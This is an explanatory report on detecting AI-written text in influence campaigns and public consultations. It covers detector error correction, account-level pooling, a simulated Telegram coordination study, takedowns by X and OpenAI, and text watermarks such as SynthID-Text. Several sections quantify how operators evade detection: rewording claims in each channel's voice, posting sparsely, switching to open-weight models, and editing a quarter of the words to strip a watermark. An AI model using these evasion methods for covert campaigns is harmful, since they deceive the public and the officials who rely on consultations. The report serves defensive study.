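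Estimates for social media are lower but older. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) ran Fast-DetectGPT on comments posted in 51 large Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. In some communities, the share of AI-written comments approached 9% in certain months. It never exceeded 1.3% in the discussion communities, which included r/changemyview and r/politics. The researchers counted only very confident flags and comments of at least 250 tokens, which left 9 million of 38 million comments. The figures are therefore cautious and don't cover short comments.

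*Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI text in collections of disinformation and political posts, combining two detectors and counting only confident verdicts. Among social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined, the flagged share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023. In a sample of posts on X about the 2024 US election, the share reached 2.39% in November.

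The same study shows that AI authorship is a poor guide to whether a text is true. In a collection of news articles about US elections, the detectors flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones. If half of all articles were fake, a flag would raise the chance that an article is fake only from 50% to 56%.

At any of these shares, even a perfect detector would flag mostly harmless posts. If 1% of the platform's daily posts were harmless AI text, campaign posts would make up 9% of the detector's flags. At 10% harmless AI text they would make up 1%, and at 50% they would make up 0.2%.

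### Correcting the total for detector errors

A detector's flagged share is not the share of text that AI wrote. It includes some human text and leaves out the AI text that the detector missed. If AI wrote a share *p* of the texts, the detector flags *p* × *d* of all texts correctly and (1 − *p*) × *f* wrongly. Adding the two gives the flagged share, and solving for *p*, the prevalence, gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

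On the platform with 20.1 million AI-written posts, the weaker detector, which has a false positive rate of 1%, flags 18.9% of all posts. The formula gives (18.889 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 20.1%, which is the true share of AI-written posts. The flags include 799,000 human posts. The platform doesn't know which ones they are, but it only needs their likely number to estimate how many posts are AI-written.

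That makes measuring totals much easier than judging individual posts. The platform doesn't have to check every post. If it knew the detector's error rates, a random sample of 10,000 posts would give the share of AI text to within about one percentage point. The Pew Research Center, which published Bestvater and colleagues' study, compared the open version of Pangram with a commercial one on 62,370 pages. The two versions gave different results for 4% of the pages, but their estimates of the total were reasonably close and showed the same rise over time.

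*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applies the formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen adjustment, to computer science papers. One of the paper's methods uses adjectives to estimate the share of AI text in a whole collection. For 2020 to 2022, when language models can have written hardly any papers, the method attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI. Without a correction, it would have exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of paper.

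After the correction, the researchers estimated that 28% of review papers and 19% of other papers in 2025 were AI-written. Pangram, which had flagged none of the older papers they tested, gave estimates of 43% and 23%. Both methods found AI text to be more common in review papers, but Pangram's estimates were higher. The researchers also estimate that AI wrote almost six times as many non-review papers as review papers, because reviews are much less common.

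Macko and colleagues corrected their figures differently. In their tests on labelled texts, at least 93% of flags were right, so they concluded that AI had generated or modified at least 1.7% of the fact-checked posts from 2023. But AI had written half or more of the texts in those tests, and precision falls when AI text is rarer. On labelled social media posts, their combined detector had a detection rate of 49.9% and a false positive rate of 1.08%. With these rates, the formula gives:

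(1.85 − 1.08) ÷ (49.9 − 1.08) = 1.6%

The total is close to Macko and colleagues' figure because the number of wrong flags happens to almost equal the number of missed AI texts, but only about 43% of the flags would be right. Across the whole sample of election posts, 0.9% were flagged. That is below the false positive rate of 1.08%, so false positives alone could explain every flag.

The error rates in the formula must therefore come from text similar to what is being measured. Visokay and colleagues estimated false positives from pages archived before 2022, separately for different languages, lengths and types of website. A platform could do the same with its own old posts.

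The detection rate is harder to measure because nobody knows which recent posts an AI wrote. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* gives this as the reason it could not estimate how many AI-written essays GPTZero missed. Visokay and colleagues took the detection rate from labelled test collections, and it depended heavily on which ones they used. The open version of Pangram detected 90% of fully AI-written English texts when they included a collection related to its training data, and about 73% when they left it out. Using the higher figure would have made their estimate of AI text on the web about 20% too low.

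Mistakes in the false positive rate matter most when AI text is rare. Suppose the platform enters a rate of 1% into the formula, but the true rate is 4.5%. If AI wrote 20.1% of the posts, the formula gives 23%, which is a useful estimate. If AI wrote only 0.1% of them, the formula gives 4%, which is forty times the true share.

Even an accurate total includes all AI-written posts, not only those from covert campaigns. To estimate the campaigns' share, the platform would have to investigate a random sample of the AI-written posts using evidence other than the detector's results.

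### Bursts of suspicious responses

The same detector can be far more useful where campaign text is common. Suppose 500 comments about the solar farm arrive through the county's web form in one night. One operator sent 400 of them, all AI-written. Residents sent the other 100, 20 of which were written with a chatbot. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector flags 360 campaign comments, 18 comments that residents wrote with a chatbot and 4 that they wrote without one. About 94% of the flagged comments come from the campaign, compared with only 0.4% on the platform.

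The high precision comes from the high base rate, which the detector can't establish by itself. If a residents' association had asked its members to write that evening and most had used the same chatbot, the detector might flag just as many comments even though no one was being deceptive. The county would need evidence from outside the text, such as how the comments arrived or which accounts sent them.

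A British consultation shows how high the base rate can get. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes research by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore on a 2023 government consultation about smoking and youth vaping. The health department attributed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) to bots. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* reports nearly 28,000 responses, which matches the number left after the department removed the fake ones.

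Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) adds that, in the study, 81% of all responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while 80% of the responses the department accepted supported them.

A text detector would have been useless here despite the high base rate, because the fake responses contained only multiple-choice answers. The department said these responses didn't fit the way people move through the form, and were often duplicates sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses. It refused to release the underlying data, so Maani and Gilmore could not check whether it had also thrown out genuine responses.

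## Judging accounts and campaigns instead of single posts

The British health department found the fake responses by comparing them with one another, because a single set of ticked boxes reveals almost nothing. Platforms can compare posts in the same way. A detector that is too weak to classify one short post may still be able to classify an account with fifty posts, and posts by seemingly unconnected people may share a pattern that points to a single operator.

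### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a detector catches 30% of an operator's posts and wrongly flags 1% of a person's. The platform flags an account only if the detector has flagged at least five of its last 50 posts. On average, an operator's account would have 15 flagged posts and a person's account would have 0.5.

If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it flags exactly *k* of the 50 posts is:

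P(k) = C(50, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

*q* is the chance that the detector flags any one post, and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* posts out of 50. Adding the results for zero to four flags gives the chance that the rule doesn't flag an account. That chance is 0.02% for an operator's account, so the rule catches nearly all such accounts. It wrongly flags about 1.5 people in 10,000.

This greatly improves precision. On a platform with a million equally active accounts, 1,000 of which belong to campaigns, only 3% of flagged posts would come from a campaign. The five-flag rule would pick out almost all of the 1,000 campaign accounts and about 146 belonging to ordinary people, a precision of 87%.

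The gain depends on having many posts from each account, and an operator can prevent that by spreading the posts over more accounts. The table shows what happens if the platform always requires enough flags to keep wrongly flagged people below 2 in 10,000:

| Posts per account | Flags required | Campaign accounts caught | People wrongly flagged, per 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5 | 99.98% | 1.5 |
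| 20 | 4 | 89% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 62% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 16% | 0.1 |

No rule of this kind can meet the limit when each account has only one post, because the detector flags 100 in 10,000 people on a single post. The county's 400 letters have this problem, since each came under a different name.

### Errors that repeat

A detector's errors are correlated, because a person whose style is wrongly flagged once is likely to be wrongly flagged again. Depending on the detector, this may include some non-native writers.

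Suppose one person in fifty has a style that gets 30% of their posts flagged, and the detector flags only 0.4% of everyone else's posts. The overall false positive rate is still about 1%, but nearly everyone with that style will reach five flags, so the rule flags about 200 people in 10,000 instead of 1.5. On the platform with a million accounts, that is about 20,000 people alongside 1,000 campaign accounts, and precision falls from 87% to 5%.

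Detection errors can also repeat across posts from the same operator. A detector with a 30% detection rate might catch nearly every post by careless operators and almost none by an operator with a well-disguised model. Checking more posts from the well-disguised accounts would not help then.

A platform can avoid the independence assumption by testing the rule on whole accounts. It could take accounts that had at least 50 posts before ChatGPT existed, run the detector on those posts and count how many accounts reach five flags. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 1.5 in 10,000, it would need to test about 20,000 such accounts and find none that reach five flags.

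Even that test wouldn't protect someone who translates every post with a chatbot from being wrongly flagged. Pooling posts gives the platform stronger evidence that an AI wrote the text, but not that the text is part of a covert campaign.

### Pooling posts by user, time and topic

When an operator uses each account only briefly, the platform can pool posts across accounts instead. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) tested a method that scores each message with a detector, then looks for concentrations of suspicious messages by user, period and topic. A burst of AI-written posts on a new topic could stand out even if no single account had posted much.

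The researchers created artificial campaigns for the test by planting GPT-written messages in streams of real posts, so they knew which messages the method should find. A RoBERTa-type detector worked best of those they tried, and the combined method recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns.

They then applied it to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. Nobody knows which of these posts were actually AI-written or coordinated. A constant false positive rate could not by itself produce a rise, but the rate may change as new topics and users enter the conversation. In Macko and colleagues' sample of posts about the same election, false positives alone could explain every post flagged as AI-written.

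A result pooled across accounts also applies to the group, not to each member. Suppose the county receives 50 letters from 50 senders in one evening, all making the same argument about farmland, and applies the five-flag rule to the whole batch. If an operator wrote only 30 of them and residents wrote the other 20, the batch would still reach five flags about 97% of the time. The county would have good reason to investigate, but discarding the batch would also discard the residents' letters.

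### Comparing accounts with one another

Platforms can also look for coordination without determining whether an AI wrote the posts. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, published in 2022, found very similar patterns in campaigns from several continents. It attributes these patterns to the workers' lack of motivation. People paid to pose as a grassroots movement spend little time giving each account its own personality, so the accounts repeat one another.

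A language model removes much of that difficulty, because it can write a new version of the same message for every account. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested which signs of coordination remain. The study collected 1.07 million messages, dated March to August 2025, from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service on which a channel broadcasts to its subscribers. About a fifth of the messages concern Israel's conflicts with Gaza and Iran.

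The researchers added invented campaigns to this archive without posting anything on Telegram. A typical campaign had ten channels, each of which imitated the style of a real channel and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus four posts pushing a fictional claim, such as that a made-up relief group was diverting aid convoys. The campaigns differed in whether the channels copied or reworded the claim, whether they posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours, and whether they shared a link.

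Five detectors looked for pairs of channels that behaved alike, based on identical text, shared links, posting times, similar wording and similar meaning. To compare meaning, software turns each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian.

Large news channels will often match simply because they publish so much about the same events. Except for the one based on posting times, the detectors therefore divide the number of matches by the channels' output:

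strength of tie = matching pairs of posts ÷ √(posts by channel A × posts by channel B)

If two small channels publish 100 posts each and have 20 matching pairs, their tie is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. Two news outlets with 2,000 posts each and 60 matching pairs have a tie of only 0.03. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

The table gives the AUROC for campaigns of ten channels, where 0.5 is chance:

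| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Posting times | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copied, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
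| Restated in each channel's own voice, spread out, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Identical text, shared links and posting times each expose only operators who make that particular mistake, and an operator with a language model can avoid all three with almost no effort. Comparing posts by meaning detected every campaign that published four posts a day per channel, including those that mixed English and Russian and those hidden in the heavy traffic of the Iran–Israel war.

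At one post a day, the AUROC of 0.94 still looks good, but an analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would find one campaign channel on average. When each channel restated the claim in its own voice, the analyst would usually find none. The real channels that most resembled each other scored higher than the campaign.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the quiet campaigns but also flags more real channels. To find eight of the ten channels in the campaign that was hardest to detect, the detector had to flag 16.6% of real channels, or roughly 32. Only about a fifth of the flagged channels would belong to the campaign. For the campaigns with four posts a day, it reached the same detection rate while flagging at most 0.3% of real channels.

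The rate of these false positives varied across political communities. In the hardest case, the detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. During the war, however, the detector that compared wording flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels. The groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The channels most likely to be wrongly flagged were those that relay the same sources or repeat one another, which is legal and often done openly.

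Posting less on each channel also makes more work for the operator. An operator who cuts each channel from four posts a day to one needs four times as many channels to publish the same amount, and has to set up and maintain all of them.

These results come from a simulated attack, and real operators may be harder to find. The planted channels had only two weeks of history, and one language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote all their posts. Real operators can use accounts with years of history, adapt when a platform removes some of them, or mix people with software.

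Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested the detectors on an artificial conversation, in which the same model played 100 Telegram channels reacting to real messages from official sources. Every detector failed, including the one based on similarity of meaning, which had an AUROC of only about 0.6. By that detector's measure, the simulated channels were about 40 times as alike as the real ones, so a campaign could not stand out. This mostly reflects a flaw in the simulation, but real conversations might also become more alike as more people write with chatbots.

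Some of the simulated channels picked up the campaign's claim and repeated it in their own words. The detector flagged several of them as part of the campaign. A detector that looks only at similarity of meaning can't distinguish an operator's accounts from the accounts of people the operator has persuaded.

The method has a more basic problem for the county. If every resident sends one letter, both post counts in the formula are 1, and any two letters with the same argument have the strongest possible tie. Residents who object to the same solar farm will naturally make the same arguments, so the county could use similarity only to group letters to examine more closely.

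### How real operations came to light

Yang and Menczer's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes a network of over a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. The accounts also replied to and retweeted each other. The paper reports that this coordination could expose the accounts, while the best text classifiers of the time could not tell them from human users. Detectors have improved since then, so the failure is mainly of historical interest.

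Careless operators can also reveal themselves. Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations*, describe how researchers that year found thousands of accounts with a keyword search for a chatbot's standard refusal messages, which the operators had posted without reading. The search required no AI-text detector. Goldstein and Lohn expected operators to start filtering out these messages, but such slips still happen. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked instructions and repeated text to reconstruct how an AI-driven campaign produced its material.

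The Chinese network that X removed in 2026 was far larger. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X announced in late August that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them posted about American AI and energy policy, complaining about electricity prices, strain on the grid and data-centre companies' profits. These are ordinary subjects of public debate, so someone who read only those posts would have had little reason to connect them to a huge bot farm.

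It is unclear what first led X to the network, but X credited an investigation by its safety team, not a text detector. DiResta, who used to study such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, says platforms can see account evidence that outsiders can't, including internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections between accounts. This evidence can show that a network operates from China without establishing who runs it or whether the government directs it.

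It also doesn't show that anybody paid attention. DiResta gives the example of six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed in 2022, before the US midterm elections. They had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes. Twitter gave the data to outside researchers, who could check its conclusions and measure the networks' reach. DiResta describes the 2026 announcement as X's first public takedown in years.

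OpenAI's records of its own users exposed the two operations described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). A Russian group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to its superiors about what it had done. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, as saying that this attempt to save work "helped get them caught".

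A text detector would have found little to flag in much of the Russian operation's published work. The group ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by these recruits. The group did use ChatGPT to make some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but AI-made fakes were a minority of its work.

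The operation's most far-reaching success may have started with an email. The operators claimed to have emailed schools while posing as an education authority in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. Peruvian media reported one such event, and a member of the European Parliament reacted to a Polish report about it. No method that pools dozens of posts would have detected that email. However, OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had not caused.

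The Iranian operation used AI more directly. Its operators polished long English articles with ChatGPT and pitched them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles on roughly a dozen websites, some with large audiences. A good detector might have flagged the articles, but they were deceptive because the operators invented the authors and did not disclose who employed them.

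The operators also generated batches of social media comments, the kind of activity that account-level detection is best suited to find, but few people responded to them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that, on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, OpenAI rated the comments 2, the articles 4, and the Russian operation 5. Across the 30 covert operations it has exposed, OpenAI found that those placing material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. Better detection of fake accounts would therefore miss some of the most effective campaigns.

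### What an AI provider can and cannot see

An AI provider can see the operator's instructions as well as the finished text. A request for 20 comments in the voices of 20 different residents reveals an intention that no single comment would. The provider may also see drafts, internal reports and a pitch to an editor from an invented author, sometimes before publication. OpenAI noticed, for example, that the Iranian operators wrote most of their prompts in Persian and hid their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another country.

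Many requests are less revealing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of activities that may be innocent or part of an abusive operation, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. A provider that banned everyone who asked for a political text in another language would mostly ban legitimate users.

Evidence from elsewhere can help interpret such requests. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A platform that finds a group of connected accounts can pass details to the provider, which may then find who wrote their posts. The provider can also tell the platform about accounts the platform had missed.

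Each company sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. When an operator divides the work among several providers, each sees a less suspicious part of it. An operator who loses an account can also move to a competitor.

When a campaign uses an open-weight model, there may be no provider to notice it. The maker publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The maker never sees the prompts, can't ban the user and has no records to search. Antonakaki and Ioannidis needed only one graphics processor, though an expensive one designed for data centres, to run the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B for their test campaign. The detectors had to find that campaign from its posts alone.

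Goldstein and Lohn predicted in 2023 that operators would move to open models or to companies that don't monitor their users, and that provider monitoring would eventually reveal only a small share of campaigns. The operations that OpenAI has exposed can't show whether this has happened or how many campaigns exist, because OpenAI could only have caught operators who used its models.

If an operator runs a model privately, a platform still has its account data, and intelligence agencies may be able to break into the operator's systems. Goldstein and Lohn expect the agencies to miss many campaigns and to keep secret some of those they find. Unless somebody warns the county, it has only the letters and whatever its web form recorded when they arrived.

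## Checking for watermarks and provider records

Some of the county's letters may contain a watermark that an AI provider built into its model's word choices and can test for. A provider can also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies for a match. Neither method depends on AI text sounding different from human text, but both work only on text from providers that use them.

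### How SynthID-Text marks a text

Google was the first company known to watermark a chatbot's text on a large scale. Its method, SynthID-Text, replaces the usual random pick of the next token with a knockout tournament whose scores depend on a secret key (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

Suppose the model has written "The county should protect", and each word counts as one token. The software combines the key with these four words to calculate a seed, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key and words. The seed gives every candidate for the next word a score of 0 or 1 in each round of the tournament. With three rounds, the scores might be:

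| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| farmland | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| fields | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| soil | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The software then draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. Suppose it draws "farmland" four times, "fields" three times and "soil" once, and pairs them at random. The word with the higher score in that round wins, and the software breaks ties at random. In round 1, "fields" beats "farmland" in two pairs, another pair contains two copies of "farmland", so "farmland" advances, and "soil" wins a tie against "fields". In round 2, "farmland" beats one "fields" and "soil" beats the other. "Farmland" beats "soil" in the final, so the model writes "farmland". For the next word, the software calculates a new seed from "county should protect farmland".

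Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Drawing the candidates one by one would take more than a billion draws per word, so the software uses a faster calculation with the same result.

Averaged across all seeds, the tournament leaves each word's probability unchanged. Suppose "farmland" and "fields" each have a probability of 0.5, and there is only one round with two draws. If "farmland" scores 1 and "fields" scores 0, "farmland" wins unless both draws are "fields", so its chance is 75%. If the scores are reversed, its chance is 25%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. The average across all seeds is still 50%. But words that score 1 win more often, so the winning word's average score is 0.625 rather than 0.5, and this excess is the watermark.

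Google tested whether users noticed a difference by sending some Gemini queries to a watermarked model and comparing about 20 million responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within chance variation. People who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference either. On one model, the watermark made each token take 0.57% longer. The watermark also slightly reduces the variety among answers to the same question.

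### Testing for the mark

A checker is software that tests a text for the mark. It needs the key but not the language model. For each word, it recalculates the seed from the key and the four preceding words, then looks up the word's scores. It then averages the scores over the whole text. Text written without the key gets 0s and 1s about equally often, so its average is close to 0.5.

With one round and *n* scored words, the distance from chance is:

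standard deviations from chance = (average score − 0.5) ÷ (0.5 ÷ √n)

*TextSeal* (2026), which introduces a rival watermark, uses a formula of this kind to test SynthID-Text. If marked letters average 0.57, a 200-token letter is about 2 standard deviations from chance, a result that about 2% of unmarked letters would match or exceed. At the same average, quadrupling the length to 800 tokens doubles the distance to about 4 standard deviations, which only 1 in 27,000 unmarked letters would reach.

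Editing weakens the mark quickly because each word's score depends on that word and the four before it. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, the chance that all five stay the same is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The other scores become random and average 0.5, so the letter's average drops from 0.57 to about 0.52. The checker would need nearly 18 times as much text to be as certain as before.

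The table shows the share of marked letters that this simplified checker would catch, with its threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked letters:

| Length in tokens | Unedited | 10% of words changed | 25% of words changed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| 200 | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| 800 | 95% | 50% | 8% |

If a resident replaced the last quarter of an 800-token letter with her own paragraph, the rest would keep its scores, and the checker would still catch the letter about 74% of the time. Software that makes the same number of changes by swapping words throughout the letter lowers the detection rate much more.

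The mark is also weak where the model has few plausible choices for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, after which only "Mathematica" is right. If every draw in the tournament is the same word, that word's scores are as random as in unmarked text. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to vary less in their choice of next word, so marks could become harder to detect as models improve.

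Companies' watermarks are stronger than the simplified one, but they weaken in the same way. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own results for its method, textGrain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the checker detected about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI described the detection rates for mathematics as "substantially lower".

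The checker caught 92% of the unedited texts, 66% after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and 17% after they replaced a quarter. The texts were 400 tokens long, according to *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an interview with textGrain's first author, Li Xiang.

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) reports detecting 91% to 95% of 256-token outputs at a stricter false positive target of 0.1%. In Mistral's tests, its method beat both SynthID-Text and textGrain. OpenAI had said in October that textGrain matched or outperformed the other approaches it tried, including SynthID-Text. Each company's method did well in its own comparison, so the ranking is uncertain.

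### Advantages over ordinary detectors

The strongest argument for watermarks is that their false positive rate can be calculated. To show that an ordinary detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of a group's letters, the county needs at least 299 letters from that group. With a watermark, a person who writes without the key is in effect tossing coins, and those odds are known. Mistral illustrates this with a sequence of 12 flips, which a fair coin would match on average once in 4,096 attempts.

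An operator can therefore choose an error rate and calculate how much text is needed to achieve it. A platform with 100 million posts a day might want no more than one false flag per million. In the simplified example, it would flag only texts that score at least 4.75 standard deviations above chance, and a watermarked text would need to be about 1,150 tokens long to have a 50% chance of being flagged.

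The guarantee depends on how the checker scores the text. Dathathri and colleagues also developed scoring methods that learn from example texts, and the error rates of these methods depend partly on the examples. *TextSeal* argues that controlling false positives is essential for legal or regulatory uses, because a false positive can amount to a false accusation. A county with access to a checker should therefore ask whether the provider calculated the false positive rate or measured it and, if it was measured, on what texts.

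Watermark detection has no known bias against any group of writers, and the method gives little reason to expect one. The key assigns scores without regard to how common a word is, so writing in simple English, formal prose or another language doesn't make a high score more likely. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages, whereas an ordinary detector did badly on languages missing from its training data.

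Shared wording can still cause errors. Suppose 200 residents copy a paragraph that their association wrote by hand. The key gives that paragraph the same scores in every letter, and if those scores are high, the checker could wrongly flag all 200 letters. The county should test the shared paragraph separately and remove it from the letters before checking them.

Watermarks also make it easier to combine evidence from short posts. An ordinary detector tends to repeat its mistakes on the same person's posts, but a watermark checker doesn't unless the posts repeat the same phrases. If an account published 50 marked comments of 50 tokens each, the simplified checker would catch only 9% of them one at a time. If it scored all 2,500 tokens together, the account's score would be 7 standard deviations above chance, which is practically impossible for unmarked text.

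### What the EU requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A separate rule in the Act requires organisations that use AI systems to label some published texts.

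The Code, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. It calls for marks that are, "as far as technically feasible", effective, robust, reliable and interoperable (meaning that different companies' tools can work together). Signing gives a provider a simpler way to show that it complies, but providers that don't sign must still obey the Act if it covers their systems.

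The Code generally calls for more than one kind of mark, but plain text needs only one because it can't carry metadata, the information attached to a file. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final version requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) but not on "very short text". The exemption reflects a technical limit, but it covers most social media posts and many of the comments the county receives through its web form.

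### Which providers mark their text

Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini chatbot since 2024, before the EU required it. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from new Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit watermarking to one region. Anthropic says around 190 organisations have signed the Code.

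Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now support the watermark, including several released before August. The watermark covers the company's own products and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On six of the older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words.

OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026 with a more limited plan that did not make watermarking a global default. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and its detection "early technologies with significant limitations". According to Rijo, eligible users of ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in the EU were to receive watermarked text within weeks. Businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models through its API can turn on watermarking for some models anywhere in the world, but it is off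 by default.

That difference could decide whether a campaign's letters carry a watermark. If the county is in the United States, the EU rollout doesn't cover 400 letters written there with ChatGPT, but letters written with a supported Claude model start out with a watermark. An operator running hundreds of accounts would probably connect software to a model through an API, and would have no reason to turn on an optional watermark.

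OpenAI had resisted releasing a text watermark for years. In 2024, The Decoder reported that the company considered a watermark "trivial" to get around, for example by translating the text or having another AI rewrite it. OpenAI was also concerned about non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English, and that even a checker with a low error rate would make many mistakes across huge amounts of text. The EU's rules have changed what providers must do, but these objections still apply to how anyone uses the results.

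### Who can check

Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test a text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic's checker is in a private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some companies that need to check their own Claude output also have access. The examples do not include local councils or platforms that want to screen their users' posts.

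OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use its checker. Rijo reports that the tool reveals only whether it has found an OpenAI watermark. It doesn't identify the user or disclose any prompts or conversations. OpenAI kept the checker off the public web because it might miss watermarks or produce false positives.

Even with access to every checker, the county would have to run each letter through all of them, because each company has its own key. If ten checkers each had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, together they would flag 9.6% of human-written letters. To keep the overall rate at about 1%, the county would need to set each checker's false positive rate to about 0.1%. In the simplified example, this would reduce the share of watermarked letters caught from 95% to 81% for 800-token letters, and from 36% to 13% for 200-token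 letters.

Providers have a reason to keep checkers private, because someone who can test a text repeatedly may learn to remove the mark with fewer changes, or to forge it on text the model never wrote. *DHMark* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma. A secret key leaves the provider in control of verification, but if a public checker also lets other people create valid marks, a mark no longer proves where the text came from.

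A forged mark could make a human-written letter look AI-written, or make a company appear responsible for text its model didn't produce. Even a genuine mark doesn't show that the text is unchanged. Someone could reverse a marked letter's meaning by changing a few words, and most of the mark would survive. *DHMark* therefore claims only that a text contains authorised watermark evidence, not that the whole document is original.

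*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a public watermark checker would help an attacker. It finds that a checker makes removal easier only when the attacker wants to change very little of the text, since ordinary rephrasing already strips the watermark. Forgery is the greater danger, and the paper proposes publishing half of the watermark and keeping the other half secret so that the provider can identify many forgeries.

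If providers adopted this approach, the county could run a quick check itself and ask the provider to confirm any important result. Milis and colleagues work for Meta or its research partners, and Meta has an interest in the method they adapted. Still, their findings weaken the argument that secrecy protects a watermark, because the easiest way to remove one doesn't require a checker.

### What a mark proves about a letter

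A watermark shows only that an AI probably chose many of the words. CEPA, a policy institute, objects that a watermark cannot distinguish a student who had an AI write an essay from one who asked it to improve the English. This is partly true, but Anthropic explains that if Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation, almost all the words are still the writer's, so there may be too little of the watermark to detect. In the simplified example, if the model freely chose a tenth of the words in an 800-token letter, the checker would flag it less than 3% of the time.

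Translation is different because Claude chooses every word. If a resident writes her objection in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the whole letter will be watermarked, although every opinion in it is hers. A heavy rewrite will carry more of the watermark than a spelling correction but less than a translation. Checking for watermarks is therefore less likely than many detectors to flag people who only want their spelling corrected, but people who need a translation don't get this benefit.

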